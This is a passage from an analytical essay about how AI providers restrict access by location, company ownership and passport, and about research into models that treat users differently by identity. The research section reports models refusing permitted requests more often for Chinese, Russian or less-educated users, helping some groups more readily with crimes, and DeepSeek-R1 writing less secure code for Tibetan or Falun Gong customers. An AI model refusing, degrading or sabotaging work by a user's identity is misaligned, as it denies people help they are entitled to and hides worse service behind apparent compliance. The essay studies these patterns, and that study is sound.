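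More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, had already asked the government to lift the restrictions. Others suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and which the Pentagon had put on a blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) said it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic's models, and that its silence encouraged such speculation. Any such hostility was towards the company, and foreigners would have been affected only incidentally, unlike in *Korematsu*, where the prejudice was against the people excluded.

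The administration's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against the theory that it acted on a grudge against Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI, at the administration's request, released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the two weeks of work with Anthropic as keeping America ahead in AI while protecting its security. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that it had acted without a transparent process set out in statute.

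The government moved from barring people by nationality to vetting organisations, releasing models first to approved partners. This avoids shutting out a foreign engineer at an approved American company, but it doesn't help one whose employer has no connections in Washington. It also gives officials considerable say over which companies get the best models first.

The next major export rule restricted foreign access by company headquarters rather than individual nationality. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those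 countries. The rule also formally removed a control on AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that the administration had already stopped enforcing.

The November rule therefore controls computing power by corporate ownership, not by individual users' citizenship. A Chinese student who rents a few chips for a Canadian start-up would not trigger it. The Munich engineer's employer would count as a Chinese customer because its parent is in Shenzhen, even if all its employees were German.

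## Anthropic's location and ownership rules and the hidden time-zone check

In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations majority-owned by companies in unsupported regions such as China, more than a year before the Commerce Department adopted its chip rule in November 2026. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic also added a check to Claude Code, its programming tool, that looked for users in China without telling them.

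### Why Anthropic looks at owners

Anthropic already refused service inside China, but that did not block a Chinese company's subsidiary whose staff and computers were in Singapore. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that such subsidiaries were multiplying and that companies used them to get around controls on American technology. The new rule also covered customers who reach Claude through a cloud service. Anthropic expected the rule to cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

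According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, Anthropic was the first AI provider to cut customers off for their ownership rather than their location or conduct. Within hours of the news, the Chinese AI company Zhipu released a toolkit for switching from Claude to its own model.

Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can compel companies to cooperate, so a subsidiary's work with Claude might end up serving a foreign army. Anthropic also worried that the barred companies could compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries by using distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, here without the provider's permission. This second concern is partly commercial.

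These two reasons would support different rules. A government can compel any company within its reach, including a washing machine maker. Distillation is a concern only with companies that train AI models, but those could be anywhere, including Texas.

Anthropic has made its most detailed distillation allegation against Alibaba. In a letter to the US Senate Banking Committee on 10 June 2026, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026). Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack on its models. Alibaba denied the accusation. In February, Anthropic had accused three other Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of similar campaigns.

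The figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account, or about sixteen a day if spread evenly over the ten weeks before the letter, which is normal for a busy programmer. A reviewer who looked at one account might well clear it, and would notice the campaign only by comparing many accounts. The ownership rule would not have exposed the campaign either, because people who open fraudulent accounts would hide their connection to Alibaba. The rule does let Anthropic close an account once it has traced the owner, without having to prove distillation, but otherwise it mainly excludes companies that are honest about who owns them.

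### The clarification of November 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced revised rules on conduct that would take effect on 12 November. Anthropic also clarified its separate policy on supported regions. The day before the changes took effect, Russian media reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the ban was not new and that the May and November lists of supported countries were identical.

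The clarified policy bars an organisation if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there own a majority of it or control it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Control can matter even when the ownership share is below half. For example, if a Chinese company owned 60% of a Dutch holding company that owned 60% of a Spanish software firm, the Chinese company would own only 36% of the Spanish firm but could normally choose the boards of both companies.

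Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) ("Anthropic has tightened the rules on access to Claude for companies from Russia") notes that the ownership rule does not depend on an employee's citizenship. For example, the rule does not stop a Russian who works for a German bank from using Claude.

It is less clear whether an owner's citizenship matters. Meduza describes the owners as people or organisations "from unsupported regions", while EconoTimes describes them as people or organisations "there". A Russian exile who owns a software company in Berlin would fit only the first description. The argument about legal compulsion is much weaker for her company than for a Moscow bank's subsidiary, although the Russian state might still threaten her relatives.

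Anthropic states that its Usage Policy focuses on how people use its products and does not categorically exclude any industry. The restriction on owners is in the Supported Regions Policy, which Anthropic's commercial terms add to business customers' contracts. A Chinese-owned company can therefore follow every rule about conduct and still breach its contract.

### OpenAI's countries and resellers

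OpenAI also keeps its products out of China, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted. Its published list names countries, and a rule based only on location would leave the Munich engineer's employer free to use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that the company assumes "the very best of our users" and holds people accountable for inappropriate use, but that assumption doesn't help a programmer in Shanghai, however well she behaves.

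Since 20 November 2026, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's review and approval, under a rule announced that October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval. Approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement.

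Resellers make it hard to judge users individually. Huxiu's essay *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) reports that some resellers pool accounts and sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price. The new rule affects services such as b.ai, which was founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, has more than 2 million users and lets them pay anonymously. When many people share a reseller's key, OpenAI sees only one caller, so it must cut off everyone or no one. DoNews' reprint of the essay, *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), explains that OpenAI addresses this with an end-user identifier, which lets it tell these people apart without learning who they are.

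Huxiu takes aligned enforcement to mean that a user banned by one reseller may not go to another. This would make bans more effective but mistaken bans much worse.

OpenAI's rule also burdens a whole class, since even careful resellers must ask permission. But they can get it by showing what safeguards they have, whereas Anthropic's announcement of its ownership rule describes no similar option for companies excluded because of who owns them.

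### Is the ownership rule group suspicion?

The army inferred danger from Fred Korematsu's ancestry, which he could not change. Anthropic's rule is based on who owns a particular firm, which Anthropic can often check in company records and which owners can change by selling their shares. Ownership is directly relevant because a parent company can replace a subsidiary's managers, ask for its data and tell it what to work on. The rule resembles the one that bars a judge, even an honest one, from hearing a case involving a company in which she owns shares.

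A subsidiary's clean record would do little to answer Anthropic's worry. The subsidiary may have used Claude blamelessly for years only because no intelligence officer has asked it for anything yet, so its record is weak evidence of what its managers would do if the parent company's directors faced prison for refusing a request.

The rule treats every such firm as if it would comply with government demands and had something worth demanding. A Chinese-owned games studio in Los Angeles that uses Claude to fix bugs has little that an army would want. Anthropic wrote that the legal duties make government pressure "difficult" to resist, which leaves open the possibility that some firms could resist it. But the studio has no way to show that it could, or that the pressure would gain the government nothing.

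Anthropic could offer an individual review, as it already does for organisations that want Claude's help to test the security of power grids. It could ask the studio for an independent board, or for audited limits on what the parent company can see. Even the Commerce Department's chip rule lets a supplier apply for a licence. Reviews would cost money, and an intelligence service could prepare a convincing application, so Anthropic might reasonably decide that reviews aren't worthwhile for the sake of a few honest subsidiaries. This practical defence is weaker, though, than the claim that no evidence could make a difference.

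The argument from legal compulsion could also justify far more than Anthropic's rule. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires both organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. If that duty were enough to justify barring a firm, it would also justify barring every Chinese citizen, including a student in California. But a company in Shenzhen can give orders to its Munich subsidiary, while the Chinese government has much less power over a citizen who has settled abroad, at least if his family has too. The ownership rule is therefore easier to defend as a rule about control than as one about legal duties, and that defence would not justify barring people by nationality.

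### The check in Claude Code

On 30 June 2026 a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 reported finding an undisclosed check in Claude Code. It had been there since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, but the release notes did not mention it. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the check ran only for users with an active proxy, a server that relays their traffic. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China, and whether the proxy's address was linked to China or to a Chinese AI laboratory. Claude Code then sent the result to Anthropic in a concealed form.

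Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described the check as an experiment begun in March to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been "meaning to take this down for a while". The team approved the check's removal on 1 July, the day after the Reddit post.

Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July, citing "back-door risks", and recommended its own coding tool, Qoder. It also told them to delete all Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. Anthropic's ownership rule, by then ten months old, already barred Alibaba from using Claude.

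Alibaba had a commercial reason to promote Qoder, and Anthropic had accused it of distillation only weeks before. But its concern had some basis, because Claude Code can read and change files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Huorong Security, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, thought the check might also raise problems under rules on sending data across borders. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Next Web it was unsurprising that large Chinese companies did not want staff using a tool that could detect them.

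### Whom a time zone marks and misses

A time-zone setting usually shows where a computer is, but not its owner's citizenship or employer. Looking only at people with a proxy makes the location guess more accurate, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and people there tend to reach it indirectly. But many employers elsewhere route their staff's traffic through a proxy for ordinary security reasons.

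The table assumes that each person uses a proxy whose own address would not arouse suspicion.

| Person | Flagged by time zone? | Barred by Anthropic's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian consultant visiting Shanghai | Yes | Yes, until she leaves |
| Londoner who keeps his laptop on Shanghai time to follow the stock market | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen working for an American firm in California | No | No |
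| German employee of the Shenzhen-owned firm in Munich | No | Yes, at work |
| Unauthorised reseller in Singapore | No | Yes, for reselling |

The check correctly identifies the consultant's location, where she isn't supposed to use Claude, but it would be wrong to conclude that she is distilling it. The reseller's own clock reveals nothing, but if his customers ran Claude Code in Shanghai and connected through his service, the mark from their computers could reach Anthropic with requests sent from his accounts. Anthropic probably hoped to find resellers this way, though Shihipar's explanation was less specific.

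The time zone is poor evidence of distillation. Claude is popular with ordinary developers in China, and the check would have marked them just like anyone gathering training data. A proxy address belonging to an AI laboratory is much better evidence, because it points to a particular organisation with a motive. LegitMichel777 also argued that skilled attackers could easily get round the check, in which case it would mostly have caught people who weren't trying to hide.

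### Inaccuracy, secrecy and discrimination

How much the errors matter depends on what Anthropic did with a flag. The Londoner lost very little if Anthropic only looked more closely at whether his account was serving hundreds of people, but if it closed his account because of how he set his clock, he lost a tool he may have needed for work. Neither The Next Web nor The Decoder reports what Anthropic did with flagged accounts or how many people the check flagged.

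A more accurate check would not have satisfied people who objected to the secrecy. LegitMichel777 called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust", and it would have been one even if Anthropic had been looking for stolen credit cards. Anthropic's privacy policy did disclose that the company collects this kind of data, and no provider can publish every detail of how it catches rule-breakers. But Anthropic could have announced that Claude Code checks for signs of use in unsupported regions and kept the specific signs secret. The consultant would then have had some idea why she was under suspicion, and could have explained that she was only visiting.

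A check can be public and accurate and still single out a group unfairly. This one did not sort people by nationality, since it treated the Canadian in Shanghai the same as a Chinese citizen there and ignored the Chinese citizen in California. However, Anthropic also bars use from Russia and Iran, and the check did not test for Moscow's or Tehran's time zone. Distillation may explain the choice, because the four companies Anthropic had publicly accused of it by July were all Chinese. That list may partly reflect where Anthropic had looked hardest.

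The Urumqi setting is more troubling. It matches an unofficial local time in the Xinjiang region, two hours behind Beijing, which Uyghurs use much more than Han Chinese do. A Uyghur refugee in Istanbul could have triggered the check if her old laptop still kept that time and she used a proxy, although she would be unlikely to help a Chinese AI laboratory. Anthropic probably included the setting only because it is one of the two for mainland China, but an innocent motive would not be a complete defence to a claim of indirect discrimination under British law.

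Signs of a user's location can also lead to a check that does reveal nationality. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), Anthropic may ask for identity documents, often a passport, after someone uses Claude from an unsupported area.

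## Identity checks and the reported bans of Russian and Chinese passport holders

Unlike Anthropic's time-zone check, its identity check often reveals a user's citizenship, because many people identify themselves with a passport. In October 2026, Russians living in countries where Claude is available reported that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. Anthropic's published rules restrict access by location and company ownership, not citizenship, and nobody has shown that nationality alone caused the bans.

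### How the identity check works

Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026. It checks only some users and has not said what share, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. EconoTimes lists unauthorised resale and use from an unsupported region as triggers for a check. Since 8 July, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to verify a user's age or identity "in certain circumstances". Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that Anthropic does not explain what these are.

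Anthropic started the checks two months before the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government lifted that order without asking Anthropic to sort users by nationality. Both facts count against Techzine's guess that Anthropic wanted the checks so that it could bring the models back. Still, a provider with every user's passport on record could obey a similar order in the future by blocking only foreigners.

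Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from "most countries", but only physical, unexpired originals, not scans or licences stored on a phone. Its contractor, Persona, holds the photo of the document and any selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them through Persona's system, for example during an appeal. Someone whose photo is blurred can try again.

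Anthropic can ban a user even after a successful identity check. An older version of its help page listed four possible reasons for a ban, including creating the account from an unsupported location. The newer version mentions only repeated violations of the Usage Policy or the terms of service. This probably changes little, because the terms require users to comply with Anthropic's policy on supported regions, but a banned user now has less information to use in an appeal.

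### What users reported

The most detailed complaint came from the Russian citizen in New Zealand. He had a four-year visa but neither permanent residence nor citizenship, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). He paid for Claude and used Claude Code for work. Anthropic charged him for another month. Two days later he uploaded his passport, and Anthropic immediately blocked him without giving a reason.

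Meduza found similar complaints from people with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia. One user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team wrote that its systems had detected "a large number of signals" of Usage Policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding. The letter did not identify any violation, and nobody has independently verified that it is genuine. Another user, who did not say where he lived, could export his data only after uploading a Russian passport, and his appeal failed.

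Holders of Chinese passports had mixed results. EconoTimes describes one subscriber who passed the review but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, then faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account. Anthropic's revised policies took effect the same day, but Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications, so the timing may be a coincidence. Others passed and kept using Claude.

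All of these reports come from users, and people who pass an identity check seldom post about it. If 1,000 Russians living abroad took the check and Anthropic banned 20, those 20 could fill a Reddit thread in which every Russian passport mentioned had led to a ban. In *Claude устроил россиянам паспортный контроль* ("Claude has set up passport control for Russians", 2026), the Russian security news site SecurityLab found no confirmation that Anthropic had blocked most Russian users. It also noted that people from supported countries have trouble with the document check.

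Anthropic had not commented on the complaints by 29 October. By 12 November it had not said how many identity checks it had run or how many account closures followed, and it does not appear to have explained the bans since.

### Four possible explanations

Anthropic might have an unpublished rule against certain nationalities. If so, every Russian passport would lead to a ban, even if its holder had lived in Berlin for twenty years, and one confirmed Russian who passed would refute the theory. There is no such case in the reports, but there are several Chinese citizens who passed. An unpublished rule would therefore have to be harsher on Russians than on Chinese, although Anthropic's regional policy excludes both countries.

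A second possibility is that Anthropic cares only where people live and treats a passport as evidence of that. Meduza reports bans of Russians who live abroad without a residence permit, which fits this explanation well, but it does not report that Russians with permits passed. This explanation also makes it harder to explain why some Chinese users passed, since a Chinese passport is presumably about as good a sign of living in China as a Russian one is of living in Russia.

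The bans may also have had nothing to do with passports. An emigrant who opened an account in Moscow and then moved to Tbilisi could have months of Russian connections on record. Early that October, before the passport complaints, Anthropic had blocked users in Russia who hid their location. One had paid $200 a month for more than a year and connected through a server in Helsinki, according to *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* ("Users of Claude AI in Russia complain of blocked accounts", Moscow Times Russian service, 2026). In the same article, an AI consultant commenting on an earlier wave of bans suspected that frequent changes of IP address had triggered them.

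Meduza interprets Anthropic's regional rules as barring employees of companies registered in Russia, even if they work outside Russia. Many Russian programmers who moved to Georgia and Armenia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine kept their Russian jobs, so some of the users who complained may have broken a published rule, at least if they used Claude for work.

The fourth explanation is error. Huxiu describes a user who knew that Claude was not available in mainland China and at first dared to write to it only in English. After more than a year, Anthropic banned him, saying he seemed to be under 18. He said he could have accepted a ban for being Chinese.

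The timing of the bans is the main evidence that the passports mattered, but Anthropic may ask for identification because it already suspects an account, and it might have banned these users anyway. The letter to the user in Georgia supports this explanation, because staff could hardly have reviewed "a large number of signals" in the moments after an upload. Its wording also suggests that the ban was for conduct, since Anthropic's list of supported places is in a separate policy. But Anthropic may send the same letter to everyone it bans.

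The explanations can also be combined. A Russian passport might add to a risk score that old connections had already raised. Anthropic could then truthfully deny having a nationality rule, even though a Canadian with the same connections would have kept his account.

### Data that would separate them

The table shows what each explanation predicts for three people who now live in Tbilisi, assuming Anthropic knows about the residence permit and none of them works for a Russian company.

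| Explanation | Russian with a Georgian residence permit who never used Claude in Russia | Russian without a permit who never used Claude in Russia | Canadian who used Claude in Moscow last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality rule | Ban | Ban | No ban |
| Passport treated as evidence of residence | No ban | Ban | No ban |
| Past use from an unsupported region | No ban | No ban | Ban |
| Plain error | Same small risk as anyone | Same small risk as anyone | Same small risk as anyone |

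To find out whether the passport itself affects bans, Anthropic would have to compare ban rates by passport among people who have proved that they live in the same country and whose accounts have similar histories. Comparing all Russians with all Canadians would not be enough, because far more of the Russians will have used Claude in Russia. Suppose Anthropic checked 100 Russians and 100 Turks in Tbilisi, none of whom had ever connected from an unsupported region, and banned 60 of the Russians and two of the Turks. The passport would then clearly have mattered. If Russians with residence permits were banned as often as those without, a nationality rule would be the likelier cause. If only those without permits were banned, Anthropic was probably using the passport to guess where they lived.

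Mistaken bans would instead affect many nationalities and be reversed after a proper review. One failed appeal is slight evidence against error, though the reviewer may have seen only the mistaken flag that led to the ban.

An outsider would struggle to run this test, since Anthropic chooses whom to check. Anthropic or Persona could run it fairly easily, because the passports are already on record. Persona could count bans by issuing country and publish only the totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for the student grants. Anthropic has promised to use verification data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, so it might first have to tell users that it was also checking for discrimination.

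### The parallel with Korematsu

If the man in New Zealand described his situation accurately, his case is closer to Fred Korematsu's than any other known case involving an AI provider. Anthropic requires users to be "physically located in one of our supported locations", and he was. He may have lost his account because of a document that showed where he came from, just as the army removed Korematsu for his ancestry without claiming that he was disloyal. The June order and the ownership rule also covered whole classes of people, but the Commerce Department and Anthropic openly stated whom they were excluding.

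Korematsu knew what he had to challenge, because the exclusion order stated that it applied to people of Japanese ancestry, while a banned Claude user has to guess the reason for the ban. If Anthropic told him that it thought he lived in Russia, he could send his visa to show that he lived elsewhere. If it told him that someone had used his account from Moscow in March, he could explain that he was visiting his mother, or admit that he had broken the rule. Anthropic has some reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation would help resellers avoid the next check, but telling a user "we believe you live in an unsupported country" would reveal very little.

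The parallel has limits even if the passport caused the ban. The man in New Zealand lost only a programming tool, and he could appeal. A passport also shows nationality, not ancestry, so a man born in Moscow who has only an Israeli passport would have no trouble. But people don't always have much choice about their nationality. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it declared most residents to be Russian citizens unless they formally objected within a few weeks.

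The parallel with Korematsu fails completely if Anthropic banned each account because of that account's own history. Anthropic would then have judged these people individually but explained the bans badly.

### Proving where someone lives

People can easily fake their location, which is a real problem for Anthropic. The Helsinki server made a user in Russia appear to be in Finland. Anthropic expanded its detection systems after barred Chinese companies got round its rules, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. A passport is much harder to fake than an internet address, though people do forge and borrow identity documents.

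A Russian passport is also evidence of residence, since most Russians live in Russia. Suppose that of every 100 Russian passport holders Anthropic checks, 80 are in Russia. Banning all 100 would wrongly ban 20 people. That error rate might be tolerable if there were no better method, but Anthropic could give the other 20 a chance to prove where they live. The Dutch regulator objected to the citizenship indicator used for childcare benefit for much the same reason.

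A residence permit is probably the best proof. It is issued by a government and usually carries a photo, which Persona could compare with a selfie as it does for passports. OpenAI already accepts residence permits. Anthropic does not name them among its examples, though some might qualify as government-issued photo ID. But requiring one would exclude many honest people. Georgia, for example, has long let Russians stay for a year without a visa, so many of them live there legally without a permit.

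A visa is weaker evidence of residence, because it shows only that someone is allowed to live in a country. The man in New Zealand might also have had trouble submitting his, since New Zealand issues most visas electronically and Anthropic does not accept screenshots or digital IDs. A New Zealand driving licence would meet the current requirements without revealing his nationality, so the outcome may have depended on which document he submitted.

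A lease is better evidence of where someone lives, but it is easy to forge and slow to check in dozens of languages, and people who rent a room informally may not have one. No document proves where someone is on a particular day. A Russian with a Georgian residence permit may spend July in Moscow, where Anthropic's rules forbid him to use Claude, so Anthropic would still have to check where he connects from.

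Asking users for more proof reduces their privacy. When the checks began, Wu, a technology reporter in Shanghai, worried about Chinese users sending passports and face scans to an American company. A lease also reveals a home address, the rent and often the names of a landlord and flatmates. For a Russian who fled after criticising the war, a leaked address in Tbilisi could be far more dangerous than losing access to Claude. ID Tech Wire notes that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has warned about the concentration of sensitive identity data with vendors.

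Anthropic could reduce that burden by asking for proof of residence only when it is about to ban someone over location, and by letting the user choose the document and black out everything except the name, address and date. Persona could tell Anthropic only whether the person lives in a supported country, and delete the document once the appeal deadline had passed. Some users would rather lose the account than send a lease, but they would have the choice. To avoid the kind of discrimination that the House of Lords found at Prague airport, Anthropic would have to ask everyone whose residence was in doubt, not only Russians, and that would include the Canadian who used Claude in Moscow.

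## Experiments on whether models treat users differently by identity

Outsiders can't see whether Anthropic banned someone for having a Russian passport, but they can send a model the same request under two identities and compare the answers. Researchers who have done this found that many models refuse some groups more often than others, even where no known rule mentions a group. But a group that one model refuses more often may get extra help from another, sometimes with crimes.

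### The first experiments

Sap, Card and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), examined tweets that people had labelled for training hate-speech detectors. The labellers tended to mark African American English as toxic, and detectors trained on their labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or if its author identified as African American. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such studies, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also found racial bias in 2019 in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

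Chatbots let researchers vary the user instead of the text. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the user. One described Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling, wrote broken English and liked fishing and old cars.

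Claude refused to answer less-educated foreigners 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no user biography. It refused less-educated Americans 3.0% of the time and highly educated foreigners 3.8%, so neither trait had much effect alone. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise. When asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, Claude answered "nuclear" if it had no biography, but told a less-educated Russian that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing.

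Alexei's broken English makes it hard to tell whether his country mattered. A separate comparison used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and very similar language. Claude answered 95% of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian and 69% for a less-educated one, while its scores for educated and less-educated Americans differed by only about two points. Country therefore seems to have mattered, at least for less-educated Iranians. Claude did slightly better on the questions about misconceptions for educated Chinese users than for users with no biography.

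Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each after an introduction in which the user mentioned an age, gender, ethnicity, political view or favourite American football team. The model refused women more often than men when they asked for forbidden information, and it refused Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups for every type of request. Political views had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 refused 44% of right-leaning requests from conservatives and 76% of those from liberals, and the pattern reversed for left-leaning requests.

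ChatGPT wrote the introductions, and they differed in more than the intended trait. For example, the Asian American introductions always named the country the family had come from, while the Black and white ones often named none. Two sets of Black introductions written from the same instructions also got significantly different refusal rates on requests for forbidden information. The ethnic gap on those requests could therefore be partly due to the particular introductions ChatGPT wrote.

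These models are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment on current Claude or GPT models.

### Nationality in 24 recent models

The best recent evidence on nationality comes from *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 24 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, half from American companies and half from Chinese ones. The 768 requests mostly asked for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. A control set of 192 would not shift anyone's power but touched on subjects that models often refuse, such as dark fiction or how a type of scam works. The user's country appeared only in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message.

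Users from China had 36% to 53% higher odds of refusal than users from the United States in all four types of request. The odds were 37% higher in the control set, which is the closest to ordinary misuse screening. If a model refused a borderline request from a user in the United States half the time, 37% higher odds would mean refusing a user from China about 58% of the time. For a request that the model almost always answers, the difference would be tiny.

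In the control set, models refused more often when the user was Chinese, and also when the person affected by the request was Chinese. The main comparison swapped the two people's countries, so these effects cancelled out and the control set seemed unbiased. The bias against Chinese users appeared only when Martorell and colleagues estimated the effects separately.

The researchers ran every model with reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, turning reasoning on lowered refusals on average, but they did not measure whether it also narrowed the gap between nationalities.

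### Race and dialect

Some models are more lenient with minorities. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues used real court judgments to write requests for help with crimes, then stated the user's race. In 14,525 trials based on American cases, GPT-4o's rate of safe responses was about 4.6 percentage points lower for non-white users than for white users. For o3-mini the gap was about 3.7 points. This leniency can harm the users who receive it, because people who get help with a crime may end up in prison, but a provider that counted only refusals would mistake it for generous treatment. A criminal could also claim whichever identity the model refuses least.

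Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond to users who state their identity and users who write in a group's dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, they asked Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" or the equivalent for a white or Singaporean man. Others gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English, without describing the user. Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for the user who said he was Black than for the one who said he was white, but it rarely refused the prompts in dialect.

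Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety filters that react to words such as "Black" but miss the same identity in dialect. Their counts fit a more mundane explanation at least as well. Of the 1,743 responses they classed as refusals, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the white user got the most of those. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and may have occurred simply because the prompts were confusing, with an opening about sales executives followed by half a sentence from Wikipedia. Gemma also gave about as few evasions to standard English without a biography (95) as to African American English (116). Leaving out the biography therefore probably explains most of the drop, but it doesn't explain the gap between the Black and white users, whose prompts differed by a single word.

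Dialect does affect some separate filters. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the standard English versions. Misspellings that changed the text by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialect rather than just to unusual text. The gap was close to zero for Indian English. A filter from another developer was slightly worse at detecting harmful prompts when they were in dialect.

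### When the request concerns a disfavoured group

The quality of a model's work can also depend on who the work is for. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike wrote 121 versions of each task that differed only in how they described the customer, and sent each version five times. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt described no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made its code significantly less secure.

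Each version produced 250 programs, so the Tibetan system got 68 flawed ones, about 20 more than the baseline rate would predict. Among 121 versions, a few would stand out by chance. CrowdStrike also used another model to grade the code, and that model agreed with a human about 91% of the time on whether code was vulnerable. But the pattern matches Chinese political taboos too closely to be only noise.

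The refusals are clearer evidence. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1 planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model's training.

Worse code can harm a customer more than a refusal, because the customer can see a refusal. CrowdStrike suggests that training DeepSeek's model to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things generally. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to sabotage anyone. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that, in English, Chinese models refused 86% of political requests about China but only 24% of the same requests about a foreign country, which gives some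 support to the idea that politics plays a role.

Western models have their own disfavoured groups. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Khorramrouz and Levy sent models harmful requests aimed at different nationalities. The models refused least often when the targets were American, Canadian or French, leaving those groups less protected. When requests are harmless, more frequent refusals instead disadvantage the group. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Kashif, Sadek and colleagues asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, for example as tenants or colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when American. Gemma and Mistral refused none.

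### The language of the request

Martorell and colleagues translated their requests into seven other languages. On average across models, no language did much worse than the others, but individual models had large gaps between languages. The table gives refusal rates for the requests about power.

| Model | Least refused language | Most refused language |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | English, 13.9% | Swahili, 26.4% |
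| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Spanish, 18.4% | Chinese, 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | German, 9.5% | Swahili, 17.7% |
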